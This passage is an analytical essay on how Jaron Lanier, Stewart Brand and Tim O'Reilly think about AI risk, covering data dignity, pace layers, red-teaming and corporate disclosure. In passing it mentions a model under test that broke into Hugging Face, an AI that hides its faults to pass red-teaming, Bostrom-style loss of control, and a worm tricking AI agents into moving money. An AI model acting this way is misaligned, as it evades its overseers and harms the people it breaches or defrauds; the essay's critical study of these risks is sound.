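5. Engineers should therefore build ways to trace output to its human sources. If a chatbot says something bizarre, the explanation should be that it was parodying a soap opera or some fan fiction.
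6. When the output is really valuable, the people whose contributions mattered most should get paid.

Lanier calls the arrangement in the last two steps *data dignity*, and he has held this view since before ChatGPT. His 2014 complaint about unpaid translators applied the same idea to one profession.

The first step of his argument is weaker than he makes it sound. Some of the best game-playing programs learned by playing against themselves, without any human games to combine. He also told UnHerd that language models have no representation of ideas inside them. Researchers have since found patterns in these models that track particular subjects, and can make a model keep returning to a subject by strengthening the pattern for it. These patterns may not amount to understanding, but they are hard to reconcile with "no fundamental representation".

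Step four is why Lanier didn't sign the pause letter, which he told UnHerd "fundamentally still mystified the technology". The letter's question about nonhuman minds does fit that description. But the letter also raised concerns about propaganda, which is his own subject, and someone who thinks GPT-4 is a collaboration can still understand the demand for a pause.

### Tracing one sentence

Suppose that a customer asks a translation program of the 1990s kind to put "we adjourned the meeting" into French. The program's stock contains 200 human translations of "adjourned the meeting", and in 150 of them the translator wrote "levé la séance". The program estimates the probability of that phrase by counting:

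p(levé la séance | adjourned the meeting) = 150 / 200 = 0.75

It could easily keep a list of the 150 translators. If the customer's fee includes 1.5 cents for contributors, each translator gets a hundredth of a cent. That isn't much, but it would add up over many customers, and the calculation is simple.

A modern language model keeps no such table. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of internal connections, and nothing records which change came from whom. The natural way to define translator *i*'s contribution to an output *y* is to ask how much less likely *y* would be without that translator's work:

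*c*ᵢ = log *p*(*y* | all data) − log *p*(*y* | all data except *i*'s)

Measuring translator *i*'s contribution exactly requires retraining the model without that translator, then repeating this for each of the others. Approximations avoid the retraining but lose some accuracy, and they still don't solve the problem of overlap. If two translators both taught the model the same phrase, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both score about zero even though the model learned the phrase only from them. Economists would average each person's contribution over every possible group of contributors, but even 30 translators can form more than a billion groups.

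Lanier's sixth step makes the job easier, since he wants to pay only the people who mattered most, and only for valuable output. A translator who established the French translation of a rare legal term might be paid well. The 150 who translated an ordinary phrase would probably get nothing, and translators mostly write ordinary phrases. Data dignity could reward distinctive work without giving most contributors the dependable income he wanted for them in 2014.

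### His position at Microsoft

Some of that money would have to come from Microsoft, where Lanier has worked since 2006. Shortly before his 2018 book came out, he said in an interview, which ZNetwork reprinted as *Something That's Gone Very Wrong*, that he had an agreement to speak as an independent intellectual even if it meant criticising the company. He told UnHerd the same in 2023 and compared the arrangement to academic freedom, though he also said that one is "always somewhat compromised". Microsoft Research lists his New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* among its publications.

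Lanier's argument only partly suits his employer. A company that sells AI benefits if the public stops thinking of its product as an alien threat, but it would lose money if it had to find and pay the people whose work contributed to each answer. Lanier told UnHerd that Sam Altman had liked the essay and said he mostly agreed with it.

### Dying of confusion

Lanier has never denied that technology could end humanity. Three days before ChatGPT appeared, *The Guardian* printed his remark that extinction was "on the table". According to AlterNet's *Jaron Lanier* (2022), he was talking about the owners, hidden influencers and badly understood algorithms that come between people on platforms like Twitter, and about whether people could still coordinate well enough to solve the climate crisis. The remark wasn't about AI in Bostrom's sense.

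In March 2023 he extended the worry to AI. Landymore reports in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane* that Lanier found the question of whether AI would take over the world ridiculous. A car can go faster than a runner, he said, but nobody concludes that the car has become a better runner. He feared instead that people would use technology to make themselves unintelligible to one another until they no longer understood enough to survive, "and we die through insanity, essentially". AI could contribute by making fake news faster and cheaper to produce.

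In the April essay, he again allowed that people could design and operate the technology badly enough to cause human extinction, no matter how they think about it. In May he told UnHerd, "I'm not anti-doomist." Yet a television programme that September, listed in Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), described him in its own words as the guest who thinks humanity has nothing to fear, which contradicts what he had said.

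Lanier has come to see this danger as more serious. In 2014 he expected nonsense and mass incompetence, and now he talks about extinction. His view had already changed by November 2022, when he was discussing social media, so ChatGPT didn't cause the shift.

The mechanism is incomplete, because confusion doesn't kill anyone directly. The deaths would have to come from something else, such as a war or a changing climate that a saner society would have dealt with. Societies have believed a great deal of nonsense and survived. In 2014 Lanier dismissed an AI that runs killer drones as "speculative", but extinction through insanity is speculative too, and he gives no probability for it. One advantage of his prediction is that it requires no machine more capable than the ones already in use.

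### Lovers and agents

Lanier has kept to the same theme since 2023. In his March 2024 *New Yorker* essay, "How to Picture A.I.", he argued that people who can't understand how a technology works may fall into magical thinking. According to NAB Amplify, he complained that even words like "intelligence" and "training" give no idea of where the technology is weak.

A year later he wrote about people who fall in love with chatbots. In 2023 he had warned UnHerd that harm was more likely if companies told people to trust or date a chatbot. WORLD's *Falling in love with AI?* reports that by March 2025 he thought AI lovers would affect even people who never wanted one, by changing what everybody expects of love. He told users, "You'll be hiring tech-bro gigolos." Here the people hidden behind the machine are employees of the company that sells it, rather than the unpaid contributors he described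 in 2014.

That essay also has his clearest recent comments on agents. In 2000 he had dismissed "intelligent agents" as the latest name under which the AI field was selling poorly designed software. In 2025 he worried about agents that work well, because a person might come to depend emotionally on an assistant that is always friendly and remembers everything they need. The two complaints are about different things, so they don't show whether he changed his mind, but in the second he assumes a competence that he didn't see in 2000. NextDraft's *Can't AI Me Love* quotes him blaming the industry's flaws on "amnesia and myopia", and the essay didn't accuse the builders of malice.

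Lanier had become more pessimistic about chatbots since March 2023, when he thought they might be healthier than social media feeds because a person who asks a question and gets varied answers has more choice than one who scrolls. But his evidence that AI lovers are dangerous is thin. He wrote that powerful men have often had artificially easy companionship from geisha and courtesans, and that he could find no evidence that their societies became more humane or resilient. That lack of evidence doesn't show that the companionship made those societies worse.

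He still rejects the larger fears. In April 2025 he praised AI that finds new proteins for medicine, and said in The Creative Process' *AI · Virtual Reality & Dawn of the New Everything* that people shouldn't treat their own technology as a new god. Around the turn of 2026, on the podcast Beauty at Work, he traced the industry's apocalyptic talk to *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. Lanier's website lists two podcasts from May 2026, "They're Creating a Future Nobody Wants" and "The AI Future Where Humans Get Paid to be Creative", and judging by its title, the second seems to be about data dignity.

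### Does calling it a tool make it safe?

At the end of the UnHerd interview, Lanier said that if people try to use AI well, outcomes like *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* become "vanishingly unlikely, as long as we treat it as a human project".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered an earlier version of Lanier's argument on Edge in 2014. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* summarises his main concern as a machine that is very good at making decisions, whether or not it is conscious. "Good" here means that the decisions score well on whatever goal people gave the machine, which may not be what people value. The rest of his argument is similar to Bostrom's. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for. If a goal mentions only some of the things a system can change, the system will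 often push the others to extremes.

A small example shows that a program can do harm whether or not we call it a "creature". Suppose a program divides ten units of water between a power station, *x*, and a river, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. It is told to maximise electricity, which is 3*x*. The best answer is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry. The program has no inner life or desires. The river would still run dry if the operators called the program a collaboration, traced its method to the engineers who wrote the textbooks, and paid those engineers.

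Lanier's 2014 talk offers one possible reply. He imagined cheap flying drones that kill people, and asked whether it would matter if teenagers, terrorists or an AI were sending them. He thought not, because the harm comes from the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to control that part in any case. This is sensible advice about drones, but he also said that no algorithm was good enough to run them "for the time being", which was a statement about 2014. Who sends the drones also matters if one attacker repeats itself while another studies the defences and looks for a way round them. And for a system like the one that broke into Hugging Face, the actuator is an internet connection, which society can't do without.

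His own comparison from 2023 also works against him, because it shows that software can do something nobody wants even when nobody mistakes it for a creature. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing hundreds of people, after automatic flight-control software pushed their noses down. Lanier blames how Boeing sold the software, documented it and trained pilots to deal with it. Those failures were real, but the software was also at fault, because it acted on one faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had to change the code as well as the training.

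UnHerd's interviewer, Florence Read, asked Lanier whether he was just comforting himself with rhetoric about a human technology. He answered that his view is more demanding than the mystical one, because it leaves engineers and regulators with a lot of work, while the mystical view lets people sit back in awe. This answers the charge of comfort well, but it doesn't show that the work he has in mind, mostly tracing and crediting people, would find a badly chosen goal before the system acted on it.

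His claim is more plausible as one about people's behaviour. Perhaps they hand over control because they think the machine is wise, and would keep more of it if they thought of the machine as a tool. Lanier said something close to this in 2000, when he called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", so he has held this view since well before ChatGPT. It is probably true of some chatbot users, but companies also hand over control because a program is fast and cheap. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and presumably nobody there thought the software was alive. Lanier would say that the firm was responsible, and it was, but the software kept trading until somebody worked out how to stop it.

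## Why is Stewart Brand not alarmed by AI that he expects to outrun human thought?

Unlike Lanier, who warns people not to think of AI as an alien mind, Brand thinks it more or less is one, and he expects it to go beyond human thought soon. This doesn't alarm him, because he has thought since before ChatGPT that the disasters people imagine from technology are rarely the ones that happen, and that a society learns to live with a new tool by using it and repairing what goes wrong.

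### Before ChatGPT

Brand has been thinking about the end of the world since childhood. In January 2022, nearly eleven months before ChatGPT's release, Cowen asked him how the Cold War had shaped him (*Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious*, 2022). Brand grew up in Rockford, Illinois, a city that made machine tools and, he says, was seventh on the Soviet Union's list of American cities to bomb. He had nightmares about being the only person left alive there.

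By 83, Brand had seen many predicted disasters come to nothing. He gave as examples peak oil and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, and called the whole "world-ending trope" a "waste of mind". He still worried about American politics and about cyberwar, which he expected to turn ugly, and he saw no automatic solution to either.

He didn't discuss superintelligence with Cowen, but two of his earlier books discuss related ideas. *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) takes up the technological singularity, science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which machines smarter than people make the future impossible to foresee. The book is mainly about how to get people to think further ahead while technology speeds up. *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009) argues against the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone shows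 it is safe. Brand was answering environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and genetically engineered crops.

This is weak evidence that he is a skeptic of superintelligence. Brooks and Kelly both distrust arguments from exponential growth, but Brand told Cowen that he had ridden that wave all his life, because exponentials "keep going". He still talks this way. *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life* (Rose, 2026) quotes him calling computers "an exponential takeoff". He is skeptical of alarm, and that view is *held*. His prediction that AI will outrun human thought seems to date from after ChatGPT, so it gets no verdict.

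### Redwoods and a hummingbird

In April 2026, Brand said on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle*, that he expected AI to move beyond human thought "pretty quickly". He said that it already ranges over far more data than a person can, in far less time. He called AIs "kind of alien intelligences", though partly intelligible ones, because they learned from human communication. He compared people to redwood trees trying to communicate with a hummingbird that they can't keep track of, even if it lives in their branches.

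(These words come from an automatic transcript, which is reliable for the sense but not for every word. The edited transcript that Klein (2026) published under the same title has Brand saying that the hippies learned that "free love isn't free", where the automatic one has "free law".)

An AI that is faster and better read than people isn't quite superintelligent, but Brand set no upper limit on its abilities. He conceded that people can engineer these systems better than they can understand them, and he relies on specialists to tell everyone else what is happening.

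He also told Klein that AI adds a new kind of *pace layer*. Brand developed the idea of pace layers while studying how buildings change, and then applied it to civilization. In the 1999 book, civilization's layers are, from fastest to slowest, fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Experiments happen in the fast layers, while the slow ones preserve what works and keep the whole stable when an experiment fails. A clothing company can go bankrupt in a season without affecting the roads its lorries used or the courts that divide up its debts. Brand told Cowen that people mostly watch the fast layers, although the slow ones have the real power.

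Brand doesn't say what the model implies for AI, but it might reassure him. If AI is one more fast layer, the slow layers would still constrain it, however quick and strange it becomes.

But slow layers keep their power only while nothing fast can do them much damage. Humans move much faster than redwoods and have their own uses for the forest, and loggers cut down nearly all the old coast redwoods, most of them within about a century. The hummingbird is a comforting comparison because it needs the tree and is too small to harm it, but whether AI will be like that is still in dispute.

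Brand came closest to the question of what AI might want when he read Klein a passage about the bond between a horse and its owner. He suggested that people might ask AI for machines that "care back". He wondered whether such machines would be faking it, and thought that really meaning it might be part of the design, though Bostrom would ask how the designers could tell.

### Embrace it, then fix it

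Roberts (2026) asked Brand on the economics podcast EconTalk on 26 February 2026 whether AI filled him with hope or fear. Brand answered that AI will fail in small ways, which is how research gets done, and in big ways, which is how societies decide to manage it. He said it will also fail globally, because some countries will put it to more military uses than others, and that some of what happens will be scary. But he added that people went through this with gas, machine guns and nuclear weapons, and found a way to deal with them.

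Brand argued that whenever a technology arrives, critics imagine how it might go wrong, often very creatively. He called these imagined harms "irrelevant" because something else goes wrong instead. He therefore thought people should adopt the technology, get comfortable with it, then uncomfortable with it, and correct the faults they actually find.

Brand credits this outlook to the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that problems are inevitable and soluble. People make progress by finding better explanations, and each solution brings new problems. Brand went a little further in January 2026, when he told Carroll (2026), in *Stewart Brand on Maintenance as an Organizing Principle*, that progress in this sense is inevitable. However, people may not solve a soluble problem in time.

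Deutsch's philosophy also doesn't clearly favour experience over imagination. It builds on Karl Popper, who thought one great advantage of being able to criticise a theory was that people could reject it instead of dying because they believed it.

Brand's fullest statement came in March 2026, in *Stewart Brand on Fixing Stuff, Modern Environmentalism, and the Nuclear Future*, an interview with Gillespie for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He said the way to criticise AI is to experiment with it, try to break it and *red-team* it (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses). If people who do this decide that the technology is a blind alley, he considers their criticism valid. He therefore accepts that people may reject what companies build, but thinks they earn the right to object by testing it.

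When Gillespie asked for the strongest critique of AI, Brand answered, "I don't think of that." He trusts people he knows to investigate how AI could go wrong, and expects them to prevent some failures but not all. Some will probably be "pretty calamitous," he said, "and then we negotiate."

Neither interviewer pressed Brand on extinction. Roberts had set aside the worry about paper clips before asking his question, and Brand answered Gillespie mostly by talking about weapons. Brand gives no probability that AI will kill everybody, and he may not think the possibility is worth much of his time.

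He is right that practice reveals faults that armchair critics miss. His own book *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One* tells how the M16 rifle jammed in Vietnam after the American military had tested it on firing ranges without mud or dust. The soldiers had no cleaning rods at first, and some died beside rifles they had taken apart to clear. The army eventually supplied the rods, and it could learn from those deaths because most of the army survived.

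### A failure nobody can correct

People can correct a failure only if they survive it, notice it, and can still change whatever failed. The AI failure that Bostrom describes could prevent all three, and a system that hid its faults would pass the red-teaming that Brand recommends. A long record of successful repairs offers little reassurance, because a single failure of this kind could leave people unable to make another.

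Suppose that AI causes a hundred serious failures over the years, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being beyond repair. The chance of getting through them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The numbers are invented, but they show how a method that works 99 times in 100 can still be a bad bet. Brand could reply, perhaps rightly, that 1 per cent is far too high. He would then need an argument about how likely an irreparable failure is, and observing that critics usually imagine the wrong failures doesn't establish that likelihood.

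Surviving earlier predicted disasters doesn't justify Brand's lack of alarm about AI. Anyone who can look back over history will find that the world hasn't ended, even if it survived by luck. Y2K is an especially poor example for Brand because programmers spent years repairing old software before the date arrived. They were acting on a failure they had mostly anticipated rather than seen, and their repairs were maintenance, a subject Brand has written about.

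Brand himself raised something close to this objection in his conversation with Carroll. Earlier civilizations could fall while others carried on, he said, but today's is global and has no backup. He asked whether that makes it fragile or resilient, and said he was "pretty sure it's extra resilient" because its parts differ, so one can fail while the rest carry on and learn from its mistakes.

That works for failures that strike one part at a time. Suppose the world has ten regions, and each has a one in ten chance of collapsing this century for reasons of its own. The chance that all ten collapse is

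0.1¹⁰ = one in ten billion

Adding a 1 per cent chance of something that hits every region at once raises the total to about 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher, and makes the differences between the regions hardly matter. AI could plausibly do this, since a few companies supply the same models to much of the world and copies travel over the internet.

Brand's example of learning from disaster is the passenger pigeon. It was once enormously abundant, and he says that its extinction made Theodore Roosevelt and others realise they were about to lose the American bison too, which they then saved. But in Bostrom's argument people are in the position of the pigeons, which were already extinct by the time anyone learned the lesson.

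### What weapons and reactors show

The three weapons that Brand named to Roberts had different histories. Armies used poison gas in the First World War, and governments agreed to ban its use in 1925, though Iraq and Syria have since broken the ban. Poison gas is therefore a fair example of correction after a calamity, but machine guns are not, because armies kept them.

Brand told Gillespie that the massive nuclear testing of the 1950s and 1960s was a way of negotiating with threats, and that mutual assured destruction ended it. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can still destroy the other after being hit first, so neither gains by attacking. But strategists worked this out on paper, without fighting a nuclear war, and governments built submarines and hardened missile silos to prevent one. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what one bomb does to a city, but the rest was the sort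 of imagining that Brand calls irrelevant.

These cases show that rival governments can restrain themselves even when a weapon is useful, which matters for the military uses of AI. But they can't show that people could control an AI system that was working against them, because a stockpile of gas doesn't act on its own.

Nuclear power is a better example for Brand. He thinks that people were wrong to fear it and that younger people no longer do. Fear probably did hold back a useful source of energy, and the worst accidents led engineers to improve reactors. But even the accident at Chernobyl left nearly everyone alive and able to act on what they learned. Engineers had also put a containment building around the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania before it partly melted down in 1979, and the building held in most of the radioactive material.

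For the smaller failures of AI, Brand's method is sensible, provided that laboratories really do change course after them.

### Three sailors

Brand's work on maintenance contains better advice about AI than his remarks on AI do. His book opens with the Golden Globe race of 1968, in which nine men set out to sail alone round the world. Brand told Roberts that three of them had different styles of maintenance. Donald Crowhurst hoped for the best, in a hastily built boat that he hated looking after. He faked his position by radio and killed himself when he realised that people would find out. Bernard Moitessier prepared for the worst, with a simple steel boat that he kept in perfect order, and was so relaxed in storms that he gave up a likely win and sailed on to Tahiti. Robin Knox-Johnston, the only one of the nine to finish, dealt with whatever came. When he had no solder to mend his radio,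 he melted the tiny dots of it out of spare light bulbs.

Brand's attitude to AI is closest to that of Knox-Johnston, who won. But improvising worked for Knox-Johnston because his boat stayed afloat while he thought. Moitessier's approach, which starts from imagining how things might go wrong, would suit a failure that left no time to think.

Brand knows the value of that kind of imagination. He spent about twenty years as a professional futurist with the Global Business Network, helping clients prepare for different futures. The day before Roberts recorded their conversation, *The Guardian* published Brand's advice, reported by Rose, to keep unwelcome scenarios in mind and watch for signs of them. He also told Gillespie that it is important to do predictive maintenance, which means noticing signs that something is about to break and preventing the failure. He admitted that people have not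 fully managed this with the climate.

Brand called himself an optimist on The Ezra Klein Show. He said optimism is "fatal for maintenance", because people who are good at maintenance are always looking for what could go wrong.

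## Which dangers from AI does Tim O'Reilly take seriously?

O'Reilly takes most seriously the danger that companies will use AI to make money at everyone else's expense. He has said so since 2017, and he has said very little about extinction. Brand expects people to repair failures as they find them, but O'Reilly worries that people may not find out about failures, because the companies that know most about them often profit from keeping quiet.

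### The market as a runaway machine

O'Reilly made the argument in his book *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us*, published in October 2017. In its eleventh chapter, "Our Skynet Moment", named after the network in the *Terminator* films, he describes the financial market as a worldwide machine that "has developed a disdain for human beings" and resists every attempt to control it.

O'Reilly added a third kind of AI to the usual two. Narrow AI does one sort of task. General AI would learn by itself and apply its intelligence to any problem, and he called it "still the stuff of science fiction". *Hybrid AI* is his own term for software combined with the many people whose choices feed it, as at Google, at Facebook and on the stock exchange. He thought that hybrid AI posed much of the near-term risk, even if nobody ever built general AI.

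O'Reilly's comparison starts with an objective, which he calls a fitness function. After the Second World War, he says, Western governments aimed for full employment. That eventually led to steep inflation, so from the 1970s they aimed for stable prices. Meanwhile the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company's only social duty was to make a profit, and business schools began to teach that managers should maximise the value of the shares. O'Reilly dates the machine's takeover from a 1981 speech in which Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, announced that he would sell or close its weaker businesses, whatever good they did for their towns or customers.

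The optimiser is the market itself, meaning all the funds, corporate raiders and trading programs that reward a company when its shares rise and punish it when they fall. The argument doesn't depend on the market malfunctioning, though it sometimes does, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs took the Dow Jones index down 1,000 points in 36 minutes. O'Reilly's colleague Mike Loukides wrote in *Maximizing paper clips*, an essay about the same idea on their company's website, that the real danger comes when the software works properly and maximises the wrong thing.

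Executives could restrain the financial market's influence on their companies, but boards pay them largely in shares, so they also want the share price to rise. Those who resist don't keep their jobs for long. O'Reilly retells a story about the head of one of America's hundred largest companies, who wept as she described how pressure from the market had made her stop considering social good in her decisions.

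The remaining problem is the failure to change the objective. By 2009 even Welch was calling shareholder value "a dumb idea", but this made no difference because the system had grown bigger than any one company. In *What'd I miss?* (January 2018), O'Reilly admitted that calling the capital markets the first rogue AI was "an extravagant claim", but he stood by it.

### Rejecting Bostrom's argument, or borrowing it?

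O'Reilly mostly borrows the idea of runaway AI to describe corporations. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, published on 15 June, O'Reilly (2023) began with the extinction statement of two weeks before, then turned to King Midas and Bostrom's paper-clip factory. He then wrote, "We have already created a race of paperclip maximizers." He meant corporations, and took the idea from the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, who calls them "slow AIs". His examples include Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to weaken a planned warning about its painkiller OxyContin and sold the drug as non-addictive.

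O'Reilly accepts that a powerful system can pursue a badly chosen goal, and that it will resist people who try to correct it. He leaves out the parts of Bostrom's argument about machines that surpass people and improve their own successors.

The danger O'Reilly accepts, that companies are hard to correct, makes superintelligence look worse. A company is slow, needs staff and customers, and can lose its licence in court. If people still struggle to correct one, they would presumably do no better with a system that was faster than they were and didn't need them. O'Reilly had seen this by July 2020, when he wrote an essay for the Rockefeller Foundation. His summary of it on his archive page calls the failure to govern the big platforms "a harbinger of our inability to govern even more powerful algorithmic systems".

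O'Reilly was close to Bostrom on another point, though he didn't see it. In an interview from before ChatGPT, Voices in AI's *Episode 51*, he said that people should fear what he called the Mickey and the broomsticks problem rather than AI "becoming independent and going after its own goals". The name comes from the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Bostrom's paper-clip machine doesn't choose its own goal either. It is dangerous because it does exactly what its owners told it to do.

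The comparison can also be too comforting. People have lived with companies for centuries and may assume they will cope with AI too. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a *New Yorker* review of a book by David Runciman that also likens AI to corporations, objects that a murderous superintelligence would be "both genuinely bad and genuinely new". A company can't kill all its customers and stay in business. O'Reilly doesn't offer the comparison as comfort, but he ended his 2017 chapter by urging readers to control today's hybrid AI, "not some fabled future artificial superintelligence". That presents the two as alternatives, though people could try to control both.

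### Accounts for AI

O'Reilly (2023) made his first proposal after ChatGPT in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, three weeks after the date on the pause letter. He argued against a pause and for compulsory disclosure. (The page now shows a June date, but his archive gives 14 April, and ArnoldIT's *AI Legislation* (2023) was discussing the essay by 20 April.) He asked whether an "assembly line pause" in 1908, the year of the first Model T, would have helped anyone foresee what mass production did to the world. Ford had no moving assembly line until 1913, which lends some support to O'Reilly's point that people can't foresee such changes.

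O'Reilly shares Brand's distrust of lists of imagined harms but, unlike Brand, wanted regulation immediately. He thought AI systems were "still very much under human control" for now, and that outsiders needed to know what the companies were telling the systems to do.

His model is the way American companies report their finances:

1. An independent board writes detailed rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), on what a company must report and how to calculate it.
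2. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes public companies file reports that follow the rules.
3. Auditing firms check the reports and vouch for them.
4. Readers can then compare a company with its rivals, or with itself a year earlier.

O'Reilly wanted a board, a regulator and auditors for AI as well, and he wanted them to start with what the companies already measure. Medieval merchants invented bookkeeping to keep track of their own ventures, and governments made it compulsory much later. AI companies also already attack their own models to find weaknesses, filter what the models write, and collect data on how people use them. He wanted the companies to report those measurements regularly in a standard form. He also suggested a public ledger of incidents and testing by outside laboratories. He made an exception for what Jeff Bezos calls a "one way door",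 a decision that nobody can easily undo. Small models that run on a laptop might spread too widely to be recalled, and he thought regulators might have to act before the industry did in that case.

In the June essay he also proposed compulsory registration for models "above a certain level of power". He, Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar called for a national registry of large models in an article of 12 July 2023, listed in SSRC's *Press Coverage*. That October, in *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* (2023), he praised President Biden's order on AI for considering the risks reasonably, and asked for stronger disclosures.

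He also wanted research on training AI to *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for meeting several goals well enough instead of maximising one. Suppose a drug company can make a profit of 10 by pushing a painkiller on everybody, which causes 8 units of addiction, or 6 by selling it carefully, which causes 2. A company that maximises profit will push the drug, but one that needs a profit of at least 5 and won't accept more than 3 units of addiction will sell it carefully. The rule is sensible, but it protects people only from harms that somebody has thought to set a limit on.

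The accounting comparison is weaker than O'Reilly makes it sound. Financial accounts are in money, and they have to balance:

assets = liabilities + owners' equity

If the two sides of the equation differ, an auditor knows that something is wrong. A list of attacks on a model has no such equation. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests it says it ran, but that doesn't show that they were the right tests.

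O'Reilly's own history of the markets also weakens his case, because all the institutions he wants to copy were already at work before the crash of 2008 and didn't reveal the danger in time. The big banks that sold mortgage derivatives were mostly public companies with audited accounts. He quotes John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch, saying that it took about three hours on one of the fastest computers in the United States to model one slice of one of these products, and that hardly anybody understood them.

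### From AI companies' controls to investors' interests

Since 2024 O'Reilly has run the AI Disclosures Project with the economist Ilan Strauss at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research organisation. SSRC says on the project's home page that the project deals with dangers from how companies commercialise AI, and contrasts this with rules that focus on what the models can do.

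Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, published on 27 October, wrote that two stories about AI risk compete and "only one belongs in corporate filings". The one they would leave out is about a runaway superintelligence. They ask for four changes:

- Companies that raise very large sums from hundreds of shareholders should report publicly even if they are private, as OpenAI and Anthropic then were.
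- The SEC should say which AI incidents are *material*, meaning important enough for an investor to care about. Their examples include major outages, systemic failures of a model and significant changes to its safety guardrails.
- Companies should report those incidents on form 8-K, which they file when something important happens, and should discuss their AI risks and suppliers in the annual 10-K.
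- The SEC should take companies to court for fraud and for exaggerating what their AI does.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues have some evidence that companies won't volunteer bad news. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), they examined more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive.

The 2025 proposals fit badly with O'Reilly's diagnosis. In 2017 he argued that the machine's fatal error was serving investors above everyone else. He told Project Syndicate that until people confronted the rule of putting investors first, AI governance would get lip service at best. Yet the proposals leave that rule in place and use investors' interests to decide what a company must disclose. He might say that this is what American law offers, and that a partial fix is better than none.

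The project has also expanded beyond filings. O'Reilly told Big Think that it now works on protocols (technical rules for how programs interact) that would promote safety and let authors charge AI companies for their work.

### What an investor doesn't need to know

A rule about what matters to investors can miss a danger to everyone else. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

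0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

which is 0.1 per cent of the company. An investor could reasonably ignore that. The rest of the world, which bears nearly all of the risk, could not.

Such reports can also come too late, because a dangerous ability may not cause an incident until somebody uses it, and a model still in the laboratory has no customers to complain. OpenAI was only testing the model that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been filing these reports, it would probably have had to report the break-in afterwards, but the reports would not have warned Hugging Face beforehand. Even AI safety laws may not cover such a case. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one that requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but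 LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether the breach had triggered mandatory disclosure.

Strauss and O'Reilly concede that "no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk", and say that theirs would reveal urgent hazards in terms that courts and boards already understand. That is a fair argument for doing something, but it doesn't answer the objection.

O'Reilly's 2023 proposals meet it better. A regulator that received the results of a company's attacks on its own model, or had an outside laboratory repeat them, could learn about a dangerous ability before anyone lost money. In 2025 he and Strauss instead favored materiality over *capability thresholds*, which are rules that apply once a model can do certain things. He hasn't withdrawn the registry proposal, and the 2025 plan was for an agency whose job is to protect investors, so this is at most a change of emphasis,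 though the new emphasis is less suited to the danger that worries Bostrom.

### His signs of AGI

In August 2025 O'Reilly endorsed the view of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology". They think AI will matter as much as electricity did, but will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. O'Reilly compared this to Brand's pace layers. He also quoted Narayanan's view that AI safety needs no extraordinary steps such as a pause, and that even self-improving AI would follow the usual pattern. O'Reilly wrote "I agree", but then discussed only people's power to shape the technology.

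By December he was less committed. In O’Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond*, written with Loukides and dated 8 December 2025, he set the normal technology against an "economic singularity", in which AI soon does most of today's mental work and transforms the economy within the decade. The method is scenario planning, Brand's old trade, which O'Reilly learned from Lawrence Wilkinson, one of Brand's partners at the Global Business Network. Besides watching the news to see which future is arriving, planners look for plans that would work in all of them. O'Reilly and Loukides would take these as signs of the singularity:

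- a jump in ability that surprises even insiders, such as systems that demonstrably model the world and reason about physics and causes
- robots that can find their way around unfamiliar places and do useful work with their hands
- success in fields much harder for AI than programming, where it has clear problems, quick feedback and plenty of training data
- job losses across many industries, more bankruptcies, and famous companies wiped out by new applications
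- data centers that stay busy for years

They would discount benchmark scores, which companies can game, and listen to people who use AI at work. They guessed that the outcome would be "something in between", with AI being something like AGI for coding, text and video, but an ordinary technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning.

O'Reilly has therefore *narrowed* his doubts about AGI since he called it science fiction. (The definition has slipped as well. In 2017 AGI had to handle any problem at all, so AGI "for coding" would have been a contradiction.)

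He could learn from these signs that AI was changing the economy, but not that it was becoming dangerous, because none of them concerns systems that evade control or design their successors. The faster scenario also excludes superintelligence, since he and Loukides chose the phrase "economic singularity" to distinguish it from a more complete singularity. They end with ten "what if?" questions, on subjects including a burst bubble, an electricity shortage and a political backlash. The closest to a safety question is about a hypothetical worm that spreads by email and tricks AI agents into transferring money. They advise giving agents as little access as possible and keeping money away from any agent whose actions nobody can trace. This is good advice for stopping thieves and would also help against misbehaving agents, but none of the ten questions is about such agents.

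### Jobs, and extinction

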